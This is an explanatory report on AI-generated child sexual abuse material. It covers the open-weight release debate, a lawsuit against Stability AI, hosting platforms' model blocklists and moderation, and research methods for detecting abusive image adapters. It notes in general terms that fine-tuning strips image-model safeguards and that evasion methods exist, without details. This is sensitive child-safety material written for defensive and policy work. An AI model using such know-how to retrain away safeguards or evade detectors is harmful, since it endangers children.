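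Two years later, Kale and colleagues still listed the hobbyists as an open problem. They cite research in which developers recognised ethical dilemmas but often lacked the training and resources to deal with them. In other research they cite, hobbyists worked mainly for intellectual stimulation. Practical help may therefore work better than warnings. But few people have studied what persuades these communities, and researchers who try risk harassment.

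### The case for open release

Portnoff told Pondering AI that she sees ways to deploy a model responsibly "regardless of how you deploy or how you release your model". She does not ask developers to stop publishing weights. She thinks different kinds of release carry different risks, and that developers have to address the risks of the one they choose.

Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, defends openness as a way to keep a few companies from controlling AI. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, the International AI Safety Report (2025) notes that open weights let people study and repair models they could never afford to build. Openness has also helped child safety research. Creţu and colleagues used a published Stable Diffusion model for their cartoon experiment, and Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had made it public, whereas outsiders can't search Grok's training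 data in the same way.

Some of these benefits don't require publishing weights. Thiel needed access to the data, and a developer could give vetted researchers access to a model without releasing it to everyone. Schuhmann's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, especially when xAI is one of the few companies in question. But the children in the abuse images had no say, unlike the people who gain from open models, who can weigh the benefits against the risks for themselves.

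Defenders of openness can also argue that one more open model adds little danger because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is already in circulation. This is reasonable for a model that is no better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but less convincing for one that makes video or more realistic images.

Portnoff told Pondering AI she hopes regulators will one day use safety assessments to decide whether a company may release a product. If assessors tested whether an offender could retrain a model, probably no current open-weight image generator that can depict people would pass. But if they tested models only as released, they would miss the danger of retraining that Portnoff describes.

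### The suit against Stability AI

A federal court in California may have to decide whether an upstream developer is liable for what others do with its model. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images made from their photographs. In July, their lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image tools, according to Michigan Public.

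The claims include negligence, defective design and producing CSAM. Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, wants to sue Stability AI on behalf of everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures were turned into sexual content with apps built on its models. The plaintiffs want compensation and stronger safeguards.

Their case against xAI is more direct, because xAI runs Grok itself and can see what users request. They say xAI sent NCMEC one report about the stepfather in Wyoming, left out the generated images, and did not give investigators his IP address when asked. Stability AI generally can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so the case against it depends much more on what it did before release. The plaintiffs argue that Stability AI knew its models "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without adequate safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM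 lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the example of Stable Diffusion 2. Stability AI filtered sexual content out of that model's training data in 2022, and some users complained of censorship. The plaintiffs say the company then weakened the restrictions in its next release to win those users back. Their lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that Stability AI "knew exactly how to rein this behavior in". The company replied that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong" and that it has robust safeguards.

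Michigan Public reports that researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that Stable Diffusion 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. They also found that people generated a higher proportion of sexual content with a more recent model. These findings fit the plaintiffs' account, but they don't show why Stability AI made its decision.

Martin's claim goes too far, since Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images and users could retrain it. Stability AI could argue that the app's makers would have removed any stronger safeguard. But the model's unpopularity partly answers that argument, because users would have had less reason to avoid the model if its restrictions had been easy to remove. Safeguards that a determined person can undo may still deter many others, at least when they have no easy alternative. In 2022 users had one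 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had come out a month before Stable Diffusion 2.

Which model the app used also matters. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, so if the app used that version, Stability AI could say that another company decided to release it.

The plaintiffs are asking for broader liability than Portnoff has proposed in her academic work. Kale and colleagues want legislators to make people liable for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce AI-generated CSAM or to "nudify" children. That would not cover a company that carelessly released a general-purpose model. For such companies, they recommend mandatory risk assessments before deployment and disclosure of whether the developer filtered its training data for CSAM. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI.

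## What should platforms that host models do, and how can they check them?

Model-hosting platforms can slow the spread of abusive models if they can identify them, but US law prohibits the most obvious test. Portnoff wants hosts to treat models much as social networks treat pictures, by checking uploads, removing abusive ones and preventing them from being uploaded again.

### A blocklist for models

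In December 2023, Portnoff told the Associated Press that companies could use hashes to track misused models, as they already did with abuse images. She said nobody was doing this yet, but it "can and should be done" (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*).

A model is a file, so a platform can calculate its hash. Once someone has confirmed that a model is built to produce AIG-CSAM, a platform adds its hash to a list, compares the hash of every new upload with the list and blocks any match. It can also check the models it already hosts against the list. Neither check requires anyone to run the model or look at an image.

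Two companies had adopted such lists by July 2024. Civitai keeps its own list of models it has removed after users reported them, and searches its collection daily for further copies. Invoke uses a list from Thorn. In Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024), Invoke's Devon Hopkins said the company blocks listed models both in its hosted service and in the version people install on their own computers. Anyone who tries to load one sees a message suggesting where to get help.

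Civitai told Portnoff and Simpson that by April 2025 it had blocked 380 attempts to upload models optimised for AIG-CSAM and removed 258 such models already on the site. But Thorn (2025) records that Civitai had reported more than 400 blocked attempts by October 2024. A running total shouldn't fall, so there is good reason to be cautious with these unaudited figures. Invoke reported no attempts on its hosted service, but it can't see what happens on people's own computers.

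The main weakness is that these hashes are exact. Changing a single number in a model produces a different hash, so a slightly altered copy gets through. PhotoDNA can recognise an edited picture, but Kale and colleagues list doing the same for models as a research problem. They also point out that compiling a list can mean visiting sites dedicated to child abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks. A blocklist also misses models that nobody has reported. Still, it is easy to run and stops people from uploading the same file again.

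### What hosts are supposed to do

At the same panel, Portnoff said hosts should extend moderation from images and text to "the model itself". They should offer only evaluated models and take down any they later discover can produce AIG-CSAM.

Companies signed a weaker promise. As worded in Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, it commits a signatory to assessing its own models before hosting them, but for other people's models it commits the signatory only to clear rules and to hosting "in a way that minimizes" the number that generate AIG-CSAM.

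Thorn's case study is stricter. It recommends that platforms remove models trained on CSAM and restore them only after someone has rebuilt them without it. It also recommends removing models that can produce AIG-CSAM for other reasons, at least until they have safeguards.

Taken literally, that last rule might require a host to remove most open-weight generators that can depict people. A general image generator that has learned about both children and adult content may be able to combine them, and no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. A rule against models specialised for abuse would be narrower and easier to defend, but it would leave Stable Diffusion 1.5 online.

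Kale and colleagues also want hosts to agree on common policies and enforce them consistently. Otherwise a model that disappears from one platform can stay available on another, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### The removal from Hugging Face

In 2024, the AI safety specialists David Evan Harris and David Willner asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5. People had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, according to Harris and Willner's account in IEEE Spectrum, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Thorn had advised them for several months and given them a draft of its case study.

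A Hugging Face spokesperson didn't answer the question directly. She said the company does not tolerate CSAM, has safety tools and encourages people to use a safer version of the model. Shortly afterwards, the model disappeared from the site. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not taken the model down and suggested they ask Runway, which had published it. Runway never replied. Thorn thinks Runway probably removed it but could not confirm this.

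So the best-known removal of a model doesn't show a host enforcing its own rules. But in a related case, Thorn told Hugging Face about a leftover copy of the LAION-5B dataset. Hugging Face reported the problem to the user who had posted the copy, and later disabled access to it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed available on GitHub and Civitai. Civitai told Harris and Willner that it did not know what data the model's developers had used, and that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and Stanford had published such evidence more than a year earlier, and Civitai had signed the Safety by Design principles that April.

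The model also remains in use through the files people build for it. Most people who fine-tune an image model publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that others load on top of the original. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, collected 63,288 image adapters from one large, unnamed platform. About 4% of those whose base model they could identify, or roughly 2,500, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most may be harmless, but with so many available, a single deletion does little to end the model's use.

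### Civitai's record

Civitai has drawn more criticism than any other signatory. In 2023, David Thiel told the Associated Press that the site was popular with people making AI pornography and lacked safeguards against images of children. Civitai did not respond to the AP's reporters, O'Brien and Hadero.

The platform now reviews the descriptions, tags, file names and sample images that come with a model, looking for signs of minors. It has banned models and workflows designed to "nudify" anyone, and removed 19 of them. It told Portnoff and Simpson that it spends about a quarter of its development time on moderation tools. In its own online image generator, it uses a technique that suppresses a model's ability to depict certain things, and it restricts some models to that generator so that nobody can download them without the protection.

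But Civitai still listed new models without first testing what they could produce. Thorn recorded this gap in July and October 2024, and again in January and April 2025. Civitai blamed the lack of automated tests, and in October 2024 it also said that other work had taken priority. It had experimented with running models on fixed prompts and scanning the results, but said it didn't have enough hardware to do this for every model. It expected to launch a trial system later in 2025. In April 2026, a research team that included Portnoff wrote that Civitai still relied on users and outside organisations to report harmful models.

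Civitai has also changed its position on Stable Diffusion 1.5. By 2025 it was working to build its suppression technique into the model and its derivatives, but had done so for only one series. This would meet Thorn's demand for safeguards but not its demand that developers rebuild a model trained on CSAM.

### Why hosts can't simply test the models

Companies usually test a model by asking it for forbidden content and checking the output. US law forbids this for CSAM, and according to Kale and colleagues, the ban also covers hotlines such as NCMEC, even though these hotlines may lawfully hold abuse images. Only law enforcement may generate such images to assess a model, and police forces might lack the money or expertise.

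As a lawful substitute, developers check separately whether a model can produce ordinary pictures of children and whether it can produce adult sexual content. If it can do both, they assume that it may be able to combine them. This cautious assumption produces many false alarms, because a general-purpose model may have learned both from the open web without anyone intending abuse. Blocking every such model would remove a lot of lawful work, but a host that didn't block them all would learn little from the test. Kale and colleagues report that some developers avoid such testing altogether.

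Platforms receive so many uploads that any test that relies on generating pictures is expensive. In Thorn's slides for a September 2025 talk, the obstacles Portnoff listed to assessing models included a lack of scalable methods, reliance on prompts, legal uncertainty and a lack of standard test data.

Descriptions don't solve the problem either. Only 21% of the adapters the British researchers collected came with a detailed training record, and uploaders can write whatever they like.

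### Auditing a model without making pictures

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around the ban. The team, which includes Portnoff, is from MIT, Boston University and Thorn. They released the paper in April and announced the method more widely in July.

An image generator starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a picture, usually guided by a written prompt. Suriyakumar and colleagues load an adapter, feed the model random noise with no prompt, and record the activity in its inner layers as it works. They never convert the result into a picture. They repeat this with many samples of noise and average the recordings:

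Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ [(1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)]

Here νⱼ is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ is the activity inside the model at step t. The average, Φ, summarises how the adapter has changed the model's behaviour. The researchers then train a simple classifier to tell abusive adapters from harmless ones by these averages. They call the method Gaussian probing, after the kind of noise they use.

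The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on adapters they had trained themselves, about 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. A simpler method, which reads the adapter's numbers directly, often did as well or better, but it was partly recognising which dataset an adapter came from. In a test on adapters from Civitai, the researchers altered the files without changing what the adapters did. The simpler method then did much worse, while Gaussian probing did about as well as before.

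For the main test, authorised organisations held the adapters specialised for CSAM, so the researchers never possessed them. The test compared these adapters with around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adapter for all three base models.

| Base model | Abusive adapters tested | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
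|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | About 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | About 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | About 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column is calculated from the sample sizes. If a method misses a share p of abusive adapters, the chance that it catches all n in a sample is (1-p)^n. With 18 adapters, that chance is still 5% when p is about 15%. Even these limits assume that future uploads will resemble the ones in the test, and offenders who know about the method have an incentive to make theirs different.

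WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying these adapters. The method did identify every abusive adapter in the sample, but that figure leaves out the false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues are more careful, and say their results do not amount to a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

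The false alarms matter because abusive adapters are rare. Suppose a host receives 100,000 harmless adapters and 100 abusive ones. A method that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 11 is right. If it wrongly flags 4.2%, about one in 43 is right. A moderator can't check a flag by generating a picture, and would have to rely on the description, sample images and uploader's history. Some apparent false alarms may be correct. The classifier flagged roughly 2-4% of the adult adapters, and the researchers suspect that people may have trained some of those on CSAM.

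The method is also limited to finding adapters that somebody trained directly on abuse material. It doesn't assess whether a general model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce AIG-CSAM, or detect abuse that becomes possible only when a user combines several harmless-looking adapters. Outsiders can't easily repeat the main test, because the researchers withheld nearly everything about where the abusive adapters came from. That secrecy is sensible, but it means a second team with lawful access would need to confirm the result.

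### A second method

The British researchers have developed a method that doesn't require running the model, which they describe in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026). An adapter is a set of changes to a model's weights, and LoRA is the most common kind. For each layer, the researchers calculate the direction in which the adapter pushes the model's output most strongly, ignoring the size of the push. A classifier then learns which directions go with which subjects.

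They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, then tested whether the classifier could tell the adapters apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.993 and Gaussian probing scored 0.967. Across seven kinds of subject, from birds to landscapes, Gaussian probing did slightly better, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone. When the researchers ran the age classifier on 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, it never confidently labelled one as a child, a youth or an adult.

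That is encouraging for a host worried about false alarms, but Africa and colleagues tested no abusive adapters and no sexual content. Their classifier can suggest that someone trained an adapter on pictures of children, but people also do that to make adapters for illustrating children's books. A host would still need a separate check for sexual content, and nobody has shown that the two checks together would recognise an adapter trained on CSAM. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method, and withheld the details.

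Both methods would be most useful for deciding which of many thousands of uploads a moderator should look at first, which would improve on waiting for users to complain. Neither is ready to be used to remove models without human review.

### What the law could change

Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions test models for AIG-CSAM under secure conditions. These institutions could check whether Gaussian probing works on new models, or examine an adapter that a host has flagged. They couldn't test every upload, so hosts would still need automated tools.

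Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has argued for a legal safe harbour to protect AI companies that test their own models in good faith. More models would be tested, because developers wouldn't have to wait for an outside institution. The safe harbour would also let more people generate illegal images, and a court might have to decide afterwards whether a company had acted in good faith.

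Britain has chosen something in between. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, lets ministers authorise particular AI developers and child protection organisations to test models. The bill also makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years.

That offence is close to the liability that Kale and colleagues propose for intentionally building or distributing abusive models. Harris and Willner suggest going further by making it illegal to provide any AI system that can produce CSAM. Their version would be easier to prove, since prosecutors wouldn't need to show intent, but it could outlaw general-purpose models whose developers had taken every available precaution. Requiring intent avoids this, but would let a careless host escape liability.

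To deal with careless hosts, Kale and colleagues want regulators to assess how model-hosting platforms, search engines and app stores prevent the distribution of abusive models and services. They also want developers to disclose information about their data filtering, which would help hosts decide what to accept. Civitai has considered asking uploaders for similar information, but worries that it could guide offenders to the models with the weakest safeguards.

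### Over-removal, cost and abuse of testing powers

Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could "drift towards forms of censorship" without clear policies and human oversight. The danger is greatest if hosts extend the tools beyond CSAM. Gaussian probing can also identify adapters for lawful adult content, and a platform under pressure from advertisers or governments could use it to remove them. Even for CSAM, a false accusation is serious, so a person should review each flag before the host bans an uploader or reports them to the police.

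Cost is a fair objection for small platforms. Civitai already spends nearly a fifth of its payroll on moderation, and Thorn acknowledges that hosts have a financial incentive to keep offering models. The British method may suit a small host better than Gaussian probing, which needs powerful processors, if it turns out to work on abusive adapters.

Authorised testing has its own risks, because testers could leak the images they generate, keep them or be traumatised by seeing them. Kale and colleagues accept that any such scheme would need tight controls. They also concede that companies may meet vague disclosure rules with vague answers, while very specific rules could soon be out of date. They reply that doing nothing is also a choice, and leads to more victims. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to test.
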